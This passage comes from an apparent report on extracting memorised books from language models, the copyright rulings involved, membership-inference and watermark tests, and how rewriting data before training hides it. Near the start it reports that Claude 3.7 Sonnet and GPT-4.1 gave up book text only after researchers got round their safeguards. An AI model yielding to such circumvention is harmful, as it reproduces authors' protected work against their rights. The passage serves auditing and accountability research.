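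For *Harry Potter*, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok complied without any attempt to get round their safeguards. Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after such attempts, and GPT-4.1 took about twenty times as many as Claude. These figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different settings for each model.

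Results for other books were mostly much lower. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They extracted two almost whole, both from Claude. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, and the companies have since released newer models. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the researchers tried again in December, after warning the developers.

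### Finetuning and the 85–90% claim

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published in March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues finetuned three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a whole passage of prose from a summary of its plot. When given summaries of passages from books left out of the finetuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, by the researchers' measure. The longest verbatim run exceeded 460 words.

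Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised this text in pretraining and that finetuning on real books reactivates it. In one experiment, they finetuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, so the finetuning data was not the source of the text. Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well on the one book they tried, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Finetuning on machine-written stories worked much less well.

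They found further support in Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta released the weights from before and after it was trained as an assistant. The earlier version scored up to 92% on their measure, and the assistant scored 10.5 to 24.5%. After finetuning on Murakami's writing, the assistant scored 49.7 to 80.3%. If that is right, training a model to refuse mostly hides memorised text and leaves it in the weights.

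The dispute is about how coverage is measured. For each excerpt of 300 to 500 words, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a summary about half as long, then had the finetuned model produce 100 outputs from that summary. They marked every run of five or more words, anywhere in the book, that also appeared in any output. Coverage is the share of the book's words that were marked.

### Cooper's objections

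In September 2026 Cooper, who had worked on both of the earlier book studies, published a detailed critique. One objection is that a five-word match is far shorter than the usual 37 words. The software also counts "don't" as two words, so some matches are even shorter. The 100 outputs per excerpt add up to about a hundred times as much text as the book, which makes chance matches more likely. And if a phrase occurs six times in the book, one match marks all six occurrences.

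The summaries may also leak the text. Suppose a novel contains the words "Ada left the ward before dawn", and the summary mentions that Ada, a nurse, left before dawn when her shift on the ward ended. Given that summary, a competent model could easily write the same six words without having been trained on the novel. Liu and colleagues removed matches that copied five consecutive words from the prompt, but this match would remain, because the summary does not contain five of its words in a row. Cooper also found that the released code included instructions for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order, which the paper did not mention.

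Cooper argues that the paper needed a negative control, in which the same procedure is applied to books published after the models' training. Any coverage of those books would be a false positive. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorised text.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that the problem is serious. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after finetuning on machine-written stories, but its longest verbatim run stayed at 18 words, so there was no sign of better recall. In a machine-learning conference abstract, Liu and colleagues had described extraction after this kind of finetuning as "near-zero". Across the study, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20 to 51% even though no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was based on.

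Cooper's last objection is to the claim that users could get a substitute for the book "with little effort". Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. The outputs are scattered fragments mixed with other text, and a user would need a copy of the book both to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order.

Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction, since a model cannot assemble 200 consecutive words of a novel from a summary by luck. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that finetuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text in commercial models.

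### What the revised paper adds

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* adds material that answers some of these points, though it does not mention Cooper's critique. It breaks coverage down by match length. In the tests on other authors' books, average coverage was 48.54%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Runs of 50 words or more make up about 3% of an average book, and runs of 20 or more make up about 6%, so the share that meets the 37-word standard is probably between 3% and 6%.

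That largely supports Cooper's criticism of the headline figure. It also shows that a lot of text really was extracted in the worst cases. Runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o, and over 40% of *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. As in the open-weight models, much of the memorised text comes from a few popular books.

The new controls are less convincing. Liu and colleagues scored books against outputs that the models had written from summaries of unrelated books, and average coverage was 11.1%. This roughly shows how much coverage comes from common phrases, but it doesn't test Cooper's second objection, because a summary of a different book can't leak the wording of the one being scored. The team also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest verbatim run the model produced. That is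 good evidence about the long runs, which Cooper had not disputed, but weak evidence about the five-word matches. The control Cooper asked for, on books published after training, is still missing.

### When the model trained only on a rewritten version

Every method so far looks for the original wording, but generated documents such as EntiGraph's almost never repeat enough of it in a row for an extraction test to detect. If Orrin Pumps' memo had reached a model only through such documents, the test would find nothing, even though anyone could learn by asking the model that the K4 was ending on 30 June.

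The model might well have memorised the generated documents themselves. Anyone who had these documents could run the usual test on them, but Orrin would not have them unless the developer handed them over. A developer could therefore truthfully report that nobody had extracted a single passage of the memo, and data laundering exploits this.

Safeguards on output have the same gap, because a filter that matches a book's wording can block a recitation but not a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it would have recited.

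Extraction can also point to the wrong source. Phi 4 could reproduce parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but the passages were famous quotations that it had probably learned from other texts. Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out for their books by searching two large collections of web text for the longest runs they had extracted. About 90% of runs over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when they ignored capitalisation and punctuation. The web could therefore account for much of what looked like evidence of training on whole books, although 80 of the 81 books were also in Books3 or another pirated library.

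### Why it matters whether the model is a copy

Copyright cases about language models can involve copying in the data developers assemble for training, in the model's output, and possibly in the weights. A developer might have a defence for one and not another. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which permits some uses of a work without its owner's permission. Two American rulings from 2025, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, held that training on books was fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in both cases the authors who sued had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

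If the weights contain a copy, distributing the model also distributes that copy. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded a million times, and each download might then count as an infringing copy of *Harry Potter*. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, sometimes more, and can order infringing copies destroyed, which here would mean destroying the model.

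Where a model was trained would also matter less. Copyright law is national, so a British court has no basis for hearing a claim about copying in California. Liu and colleagues, one of whom is a professor of copyright law, argue that it could hear a claim if the model contains copies and people can obtain it in Britain. Developers could then no longer rely on training in a country with permissive rules.

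The book studies could also make it harder for authors to sue as a group. In an American class action, one case decides the claims of many people whose situations are alike. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation varies too much for this, even between books by the same author. Each author might have to show that a particular model had memorised a particular book.

### Munich and London

On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, in a case against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court found that the lyrics ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts were infringing copies, and that the lyrics memorised in the model could be too. Ahmed and colleagues report that OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026.

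A week earlier, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the model was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained" and so is not an infringing copy. The High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

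The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. In Munich, the model had reproduced the lyrics nearly word for word. The London court found that Stable Diffusion had learned statistical patterns and did not retain the pictures. Liu and colleagues think the London court might well have ruled differently if the evidence had shown copies in the weights. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) adds that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research, while the London court relied on expert witnesses. It warns that researchers and courts often confuse memorisation with copying in the legal sense.

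Readers of either judgment risk making that mistake. A statement such as "the model stores no training data" may be true of most works and false of a few. A court could reach the wrong answer about *Harry Potter* if it takes that statement as a general fact about how models work, or about *Sandman Slim* if it hears only about *Harry Potter*.

### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the matter for all member states. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian websites and objects to the way Google's Gemini chatbot uses its articles. Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, published his opinion on the case on 3 November 2026. Such opinions are often influential but do not bind the court.

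Two of the Hungarian court's four questions were about training. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the judges not to answer them. There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and the right the company relied on covers only online uses of press publications, which in his view do not include training.

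*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) takes the view that using protected works for training involves reproducing them. Szpunar then considers the European exception for text and data mining, which permits copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. He finds no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works and no unreasonable harm to their owners, which favours developers. Developers who trained on pirated books would presumably struggle to rely on the exception, because it requires the works to be lawfully accessible.

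He discusses the trained model itself in this hypothetical part, where he warns that some of his views are provisional. If the judges follow his advice and leave the training questions unanswered, their ruling will not decide whether weights are a copy, and the disagreement between the Munich and London courts will remain.

The rest of his advice concerns articles that Gemini retrieves while answering a question, which involves databases and prompts more than weights. Still, one distinction in it is useful for rewritten text. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a chatbot may infringe by following an article's phrasing closely enough that readers can skip the article, or by getting past a paywall, but that anyone may use the article's facts.

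### Stored somewhere, or easy to get out

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of what it has memorised. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, of everything in its training data. In an early paper on the question, *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argued that the encoding of a memorised work in a model's weights meets the American legal definition of a copy. Such a copy might exist even if nobody had a practical way of getting it out.

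Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to take a narrower, functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful, because copyright law has never had to deal with stored information that might or might not produce a work when someone uses it. This is their prediction about current law, and they consider the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several generative AI copyright cases, including Meta and Anthropic, but no longer had clients in them by July 2026.

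The two approaches give the same result in the clearest cases. Llama 3.1 70B generates *Harry Potter* from its opening words, so it contains a copy under either approach. The results differ for a passage that a model would output once in a thousand attempts. Cooper and colleagues would call that passage memorised, but extracting it could take a few thousand prompts and a copy of the book to check the outputs against, so it would probably not count as a copy under the functional approach.

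The functional approach is hard to apply because "straightforward" is hard to define. *Beloved* is hard to extract with short prompts and much easier to extract with long ones. A commercial model may refuse every ordinary request and then reproduce long passages after finetuning that costs a few hundred dollars. If finetuning counts as straightforward, many more models contain copies. If it doesn't, a developer might avoid liability by adding safeguards, even though the weights hold much the same text. New extraction methods could also make a lawful model infringing without any change to the model.

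The approach is probably harsher on open-weight models, because a developer that releases weights can't control what people do with them. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat these models worse than closed ones. They suggest lawmakers might protect developers from ruinous damages, but perhaps not developers who made memorisation much more likely through their training choices, for example by deliberately duplicating particular books.

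### Rewritten sources and the Ross case

The American case closest to training on rewritten text is *Thomson Reuters v Ross*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a competing search tool, so it bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and several good and bad answers. LegalEase's lawyers wrote the questions using Westlaw headnotes, under instructions not to simply copy and paste them.

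In February 2025 a federal trial court in Delaware compared the questions with both the headnotes and the court decisions behind them. The judge treated a question's closer resemblance to the headnote than to the decision as strong evidence of copying. He found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Lemley and Cooper note that he rejected the fair use defence primarily because Ross was developing a market substitute for Westlaw. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court above the Delaware court. The Third Circuit's ruling prevails wherever it differs from these findings.

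Under the trial court's reasoning, rewording a source before training does not by itself make the training lawful. Thomson Reuters also did not need to extract anything from Ross's tool. The tool showed users court decisions, not headnotes, so the evidence of copying came from the training questions, which Thomson Reuters obtained through the lawsuit. An author whose book was rewritten might succeed in the same way if a court ordered the developer to hand over the generated text.

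The ruling does not mean that every rewriting of a source infringes copyright. The questions stayed close to the wording of short headnotes, whereas methods such as EntiGraph produce essays that share almost no long phrases with the source. Even without shared phrases, a rewritten novel might still infringe if it kept enough of the original's plot and characters, but a text that takes only facts from its source is much less likely to infringe. The trial court also did not decide whether Ross's model was itself a copy of the headnotes, because it considered only copying that took place before and during training.

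Copyright would not protect the secrets in Orrin Pumps's memo in any case, because they are facts. Orrin would have to rely on confidentiality agreements or trade secret law, and would still have to show that the developer had trained on the memo.

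## Testing whether a model was trained on a rewritten document

Training on Orrin Pumps' memo may make its text slightly easier for a model to predict, even if the model cannot recite it. Membership inference tests for this effect. It can detect training that extraction misses, but it produces only a statistical score, and rewriting the memo before training can hide most of the evidence.

### The loss test and its refinements

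The simplest test calculates the model's average loss on a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$L(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and flags the text as training data if $L(x)$ is below some threshold. To choose the threshold, an auditor needs similar texts that the developer cannot have used. Suppose the model's loss is 1.9 on the K4 memo and between 2.4 and 2.8 on a hundred memos that never left Orrin's offices. Orrin would then have reason to be suspicious.

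But some texts are easy to predict anyway. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, point out that the loss test wrongly flags many simple texts that the model never trained on. One correction, called zlib after a compression program, divides the loss by the text's compressed size, which is small for repetitive text. Another takes the loss of the suspect model $f$ and subtracts that of a reference model $g$, which did not train on the text:

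$$L_f(x)-L_g(x).$$

If the text is merely easy, both losses are low and the difference is small.

The Min-K test ignores the easy tokens. Let $E$ be the K% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. The score is the average loss on those tokens alone:

$$\text{Min-K}(x)=-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

An unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens, such as those in a product code, that the model predicts very badly, and training on the text should improve the predictions of those tokens most. For example, a ten-token text might have eight tokens with a loss of 0.2 and two with a loss of 5. If training lowers the two high losses to 3, the average loss falls only from 1.16 to 0.76, while the Min-K score with K at 20 falls from 5 to 3.

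The most thorough test is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The auditor trains many reference models, some on data that includes the text and some on data that does not, and records each one's loss on it. The score for the suspect model's loss $\ell$ is

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{trained on }x)}{p(\ell\mid\text{not trained on }x)}.$$

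This method uses a separate threshold for each text instead of a common one. But it usually requires training dozens of models similar to the suspect one, which is far too expensive for an outsider testing a large commercial model.

### Two measures of success

The AUC (area under the curve), used earlier for canaries, is the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. The curve plots the share of training texts flagged against the share of unseen texts flagged as the flagging threshold changes. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

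Because AUC is an average, it can be low even when a test gives strong enough evidence to support an accusation about some texts. Suppose a test identifies 10% of training texts with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, although its results for that 10% are conclusive. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags, say, 5% of unseen texts, then measures the share of training texts it flags. Random guessing would also flag 5% of the training texts.

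### Results on pretrained models

For a few years, these tests looked much better than they were. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. The two groups mention different events and people. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple classifier by Das and colleagues that used only which words a text contained, without using a language model. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 94.7% of the supposed training texts, far more than the best membership test on that benchmark.

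Maini and colleagues showed the same flaw by swapping the texts. Min-K had an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, and the AUC was still 0.7 after they replaced the older articles with others that the model had never trained on. The AUC fell to about 0.5 when they compared training articles with unseen ones from the same period.

Wang and colleagues found a way to fairly compare texts a model was trained on with texts it was not. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts used before and after any given moment come from the same mixture. If the developer saved a copy of the model at that moment, that copy was trained on the earlier texts but not the later ones. The researchers ran six tests this way on five models from the open Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. No test had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

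Results on larger models are slightly better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and public training data. They matched training and unseen texts for vocabulary, and for date and quality where they could. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest tests, which uses no labelled examples. On pretraining text such as web pages, papers and code, no test without labelled examples averaged more than 0.61.

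The exception was purpose-built collections of mathematics problems, where the better tests averaged 0.86. Ordinary web pages about mathematics were no easier to detect than other text. Repetition does not explain the difference, because one of the easily detected collections appeared in the training data only 1.5 times on average, while a set of general web pages appeared nine times.

When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the comparison texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, and some fell. Badly chosen comparison texts could therefore lead an auditor to clear a developer that did train on the document, as well as to make a false accusation.

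Those tests all use less compute than LiRA, so a stronger method might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA itself in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, each with up to a billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in most tests. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 when models made a single pass over a normal amount of data. Repetition made detection easier, and the AUC for one model was about 0.8 after ten passes over the same data.

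Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that the test scored as most likely to be training data, from a pool in which half were. Of the 1,000, 713 were in the training data. None of the 713 could be extracted in practice, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So membership inference can detect training on a text even when extracting the text is impractical. But 287 of the test's 1,000 most confident judgements were false alarms, and the test used resources that few outside auditors have.

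### Pooling many documents

Weak evidence about single texts can add up. Suppose a test's AUC is only 0.53 and its scores follow a bell curve. Training texts then score about 0.11 standard deviations better than unseen ones on average. If $d$ is that gap and each group has $n$ texts, the expected difference between the group averages, measured in standard errors, is

$$z=d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With 100 texts in each group, $z$ is about 0.75, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 23% of the time. With 1,000 texts in each group, $z$ is 2.4, and chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

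Maini and colleagues' dataset inference method uses this effect. The owner supplies a set of suspect texts and a matching set that has always been private, and the auditor divides each set in two. The auditor computes 52 membership scores for every text in the first halves and fits a linear model to find which scores separate the suspect texts from the private ones. The fitting is needed because a score that works on philosophy papers may do worse than guessing on medical abstracts. The auditor then applies the linear model to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether its average output differs between the suspect and private texts.

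The method distinguished training texts from unseen ones on all 20 parts of the Pythia models' training data, with a p-value below 0.1 each time. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. A thousand texts were enough in every case, and about a hundred were enough in more than half. The method produced no false alarms when it compared two sets of unseen texts. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, since it allows one false alarm in ten, but many of the p-values were far smaller.

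The private texts are hard to find. Maini's team suggests that an author could use unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that a published version is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might predict it better than the drafts even if it was trained on neither.

Publishing a document also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web but on none of her books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because reviews and fan pages use that name. To calculate a fair false-positive rate, one would have to rewrite the rest of the web for each possible name and train the model again.

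Their objection applies to membership inference on commercial models in general. A convincing accusation needs a known false-positive rate. Estimating that rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the text, and outsiders cannot train a version that leaves it out. They accept extraction as proof, as well as random marks that the owner places in a document before releasing it. Orrin has one advantage over Rowling, because strangers don't write about confidential memos the way fans write about her books. But Orrin would need hundreds of memos that the developer might have used, and hundreds of similar ones that the developer could not have used.

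### When the developer trains on rewrites

*What Really is a Member?* (2025) argues that a suspicious score should count only as a sign that the model trained on the text or on something close to it. A light paraphrase may be close enough to leave a trace, but data laundering works when the rewrite is too different to leave one.

Li and colleagues showed that a test that detects training on a document can fail when the model was trained on a rewrite of it. They finetuned one Llama-2 model on Wikipedia articles and another on GPT-4o's lyrical rewrites of them, then tested both models with the original articles. The loss test's AUC was a perfect 1.000 for the first model and 0.539 for the second. At a 5% false-positive rate, it flagged only 4% of the articles whose rewrites the second model had trained on, which is no better than guessing. The best of five tests, which used a reference model,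 reached an AUC of 0.603 on the second model.

How well the tests work depends heavily on the style of the rewrite. In further experiments on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the five tests averaged an AUC of about 0.79 when GPT-4o had rewritten the articles as news reports or business emails, and about 0.54 when it had rewritten them as lyrics or sermons. Training on a less unusual rewrite can also be hard to detect. The average was 0.57 when the prompt asked only for smoother transitions, with no new information.

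### Synthesis Data Reversion

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, Synthesis Data Reversion (SDR). If the model trained on rewrites, the auditor should test it with similar rewrites. The auditor doesn't know the developer's rewriting prompt, so SDR searches for one that works, using a second language model to do the writing.

The search starts with a list of 23 registers, or kinds of writing, such as recipes, interviews, sermons and legal terms. Rewriting every document in every register would be slow, so SDR first tries opening sentences. For each register, the writer rewrites a few documents and extracts a typical opening from them. For lyrics, this begins "In the heart of". The writer then fits the first sentences of $m$ sampled documents to that pattern, and the suspect model continues each one. SDR scores the register $r$ by the suspect model's average confidence:

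$$\text{Conf}(r)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{L_j}\max_{w}P(w\mid\text{opening } j\text{ and the first } i-1\text{ tokens of its continuation}).$$

Here $L_j$ is the length of the continuation, and the maximum is the probability of the model's most probable next token $w$. A model trained on lyrics should continue the opening of a lyric with more confidence than the opening of a recipe. SDR keeps the five registers with the highest scores. The writer rewrites all the suspect documents and all the unseen ones in each of these registers, and SDR picks the register in which a membership test best separates the two groups.

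The second stage refines the details of the prompt, since "lyrical" could mean rhymed or unrhymed, plain or full of imagery. The writer rewrites several documents with the current prompt, and the suspect model continues from the first sentence of each rewrite. If the suspect model was trained on lyrics full of imagery, its continuations may be full of imagery too. The writer compares each continuation with its own rewrite, suggests changes to the prompt, and merges them into a new version. SDR keeps the new prompt only if it improves the membership test's result, and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds. With GPT-4o as the writer, a search took 2 to 13 hours and cost roughly $7 to $39, depending on the number of rounds.

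The table shows the loss test's results on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, averaged over the rewriting styles. "Listed" styles are among SDR's 23 registers, and "unlisted" ones, such as slides and product descriptions, are not.

| Texts and styles | AUC with originals | AUC with SDR | Flagged at 5% false positives, originals | Flagged at 5% false positives, SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, listed | 0.637 | 0.766 | 10.7% | 26.2% |
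| Wikipedia, unlisted | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| General web pages, unlisted | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Hacker News, unlisted | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6.3% | 8.7% |

SDR also helped when the auditor used a different model from the one that did the laundering. On sentences that people had rewritten to be more polite, it improved three tests and made a fourth worse.

The method often finds a different prompt from the one used to rewrite the documents. For articles rewritten as news reports, it produced a prompt asking for a list of frequently asked questions, yet the average AUC still rose from 0.793 to 0.904. Li and colleagues argue that a prompt only has to be useful for detection. That's fair, but an auditor couldn't use the prompt to tell a court how the developer had rewritten the documents.

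### What 23 flags in 100 are worth

At the 22.9% detection rate for Wikipedia articles in unlisted styles, SDR would flag about 23 of 100 documents whose rewrites a developer had used, compared with five expected by chance. If the flags are independent, the probability of 23 or more by chance is about seven in ten billion. Together, the flags would be overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on rewrites from the collection.

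The assumption that flags are independent may not hold. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scores of unseen texts often depend on one another. Orrin's memos share product names and a house style, so a model that predicts one of them well will probably predict others well. If the average correlation between flags is $\rho$, the variance of the number of flags among $n$ documents grows by a factor of $1+(n-1)\rho$. For 100 documents and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 2.2 flags to 7.2. Twenty-three flags are then only 2.5 standard deviations above the expected five, which would justify an investigation but hardly a firm conclusion.

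For a single document, the evidence is weak even if everything works as intended. A flag is about 4.6 times (22.9/5) as likely if the developer used the document as if it did not. If Orrin initially put the chance that the developer had used the K4 memo at 10%, a flag would raise it to about 34%. Orrin would learn almost nothing from the absence of a flag, since 77% of laundered documents also go unflagged. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar weakness in LiRA, whose flags were correct much less often when few of the candidate texts were training data.

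### Reasons for caution about SDR

SDR needs unseen texts that match the suspect ones. Li and colleagues got perfect matches by dividing one pool of articles at random. They describe the suspect model as a black box, but all their tests use its token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A court could order a developer to supply these probabilities.

SDR also tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best score, so a good score could be due to luck. Li and colleagues checked for this by running it on a model that had trained on neither the texts nor any rewrites of them. Across four tests and two collections, the AUC after the search was between 0.440 and 0.499, so the search did not create a false signal. However, they did not report how many texts SDR flagged at a 5% false-positive rate, the figure an accusation would depend on. An auditor could reduce the risk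 of a lucky result by choosing the prompt on half of the documents and testing it on the other half, as dataset inference does.

The largest doubt is whether these results hold at the scale of pretraining. Each model in the main experiments trained on only 100 rewrites for 30 passes, which explains the perfect AUC on unlaundered text. A 5% false-positive rate also depends on only five of the 100 unseen texts used for comparison. A pretrained model typically processes most of its text once or a few times, among trillions of other tokens, and the tests barely work on such models even with the original training texts. SDR is unlikely to do better than a test that uses those exact texts.

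Training a model on a company's documents falls somewhere in between. EntiGraph's model was trained on only two passes through its generated text, but that text covered each source many times. An auditor's rewrite might slightly resemble a few of those versions without closely resembling any. Nobody seems to have tested SDR on such a model.

### Quiz-style tests

Some tests need no token probabilities. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give a model a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and ask which is the original. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the researchers repeat the question with the four passages in all 24 possible orders. They compare the model's accuracy on the suspect book with its accuracy on books published after its training.

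ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 chose the right passage 72% and 73% of the time for older books, where guessing would give 25%. Across five models that do provide probabilities, the average AUC for telling older books from new ones was 0.921. This comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA, since the two groups differ in age. Duarte and colleagues also gave the quiz to ten people, who did slightly better on the new books, so easier paraphrases probably don't explain the models' results on the older ones. But many of the older books were bestsellers, and a model could have learned their wording from quotations on the web.

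Shi and colleagues tried a similar quiz on matched texts and got an AUC of 0.49. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their quiz scored each text separately, while DE-COP pools about 34 passages from each book. Still, the result suggests that much of DE-COP's success may come from the choice of books. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes another test for models without probabilities, based on overlapping runs of words. It acknowledges that some of its benchmarks have the same problem with dates.

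Laundering would probably defeat both methods, since they depend on the original wording. A model trained on a paraphrase might even pick a paraphrase over the original in DE-COP's test.

Quizzing a model on a document's facts can work even if the document was rewritten before training. Such a quiz proves little for a novelist, because the model may have learned about the book elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention writers who sued OpenAI and offered as evidence that ChatGPT could summarise their books, which it might have learned to do from web pages about them. The quiz could be the best evidence available to Orrin if it asks about confidential facts. Suppose ten confidential memos each give a withdrawal date at the end of a month, and the model picks the right month from eleven options for seven of them. Blind guessing would do that about five times in a million. An informed guesser would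 do better, because companies tend to schedule withdrawals for the end of a quarter, and Orrin would still have to rule out that a distributor had passed the dates to a trade magazine.

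## Marking documents in advance to prove their use

A model might guess the K4's withdrawal date, but it would need luck to guess a detail that Orrin Pumps had chosen at random. Suppose each of Orrin's technical memos names the town where engineers tested a part, and Orrin replaces the real town with one drawn at random from a list of fifty before sending the memo out. A model whose training data contained nothing based on a memo has a 1 in 50 chance of naming the substituted town, however much it has learned about valves. If a model names the substituted town for three memos out of ten, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is less than one in a thousand.

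The false town is a data watermark, a deliberate change to a document that lets someone test whether a model was later trained on it. The 49 unused towns provide the fair comparison that membership inference usually lacks, because the town in the memo was chosen over them at random.

The false-positive rate is reliable only if the owner fixes the marks and the test beforehand. An owner who kept drawing new "unused" towns until the result looked suspicious could accuse anyone. Leaving the list with a third party beforehand would let a court check that it had not changed. Even a properly run test cannot show how the content reached the model.

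### Copyright traps and random strings

Copyright traps, an early kind of mark, are sequences of text that an owner inserts into documents, usually many times, so that a model memorises them. Other researchers added random strings or swapped letters for lookalike characters. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, object that such changes make text hard for software to read. In their tests, swapping characters lowered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on trivia questions from 68.9% to 44.3%.

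Developers may also remove repeated marks without looking for them, because they routinely delete duplicate text. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, put 25 copies of a 100-token passage, similar to a copyright trap, into a collection of ten million tokens. A standard filter for long duplicated passages removed about half of the copies. Random strings of ten characters were too short for this filter to catch. But a filter designed to find marks could easily pick out both kinds by measuring how often short runs of tokens occur and how badly a small model predicts them.

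### STAMP

Rastogi and colleagues' method, STAMP, puts the mark in the wording of the whole document. A language model rephrases each document several times, using a different secret key each time. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. If two tokens each have a 50% chance and only one is green, a $\delta$ of 2 raises the green token's chance to about 88%.

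The versions have the same meaning but slightly different words. The owner publishes one and keeps the others private. To test a suspect model, the owner computes its perplexity on every version, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. For document $i$ with $m$ private versions, the difference is

$$d_i=\text{PPL}(\text{public}_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(\text{private}_{i,j}).$$

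A model trained on the public versions should predict them a little better, which makes the average difference $\bar d$ negative. With $n$ documents and a standard deviation of $s$ among the differences, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

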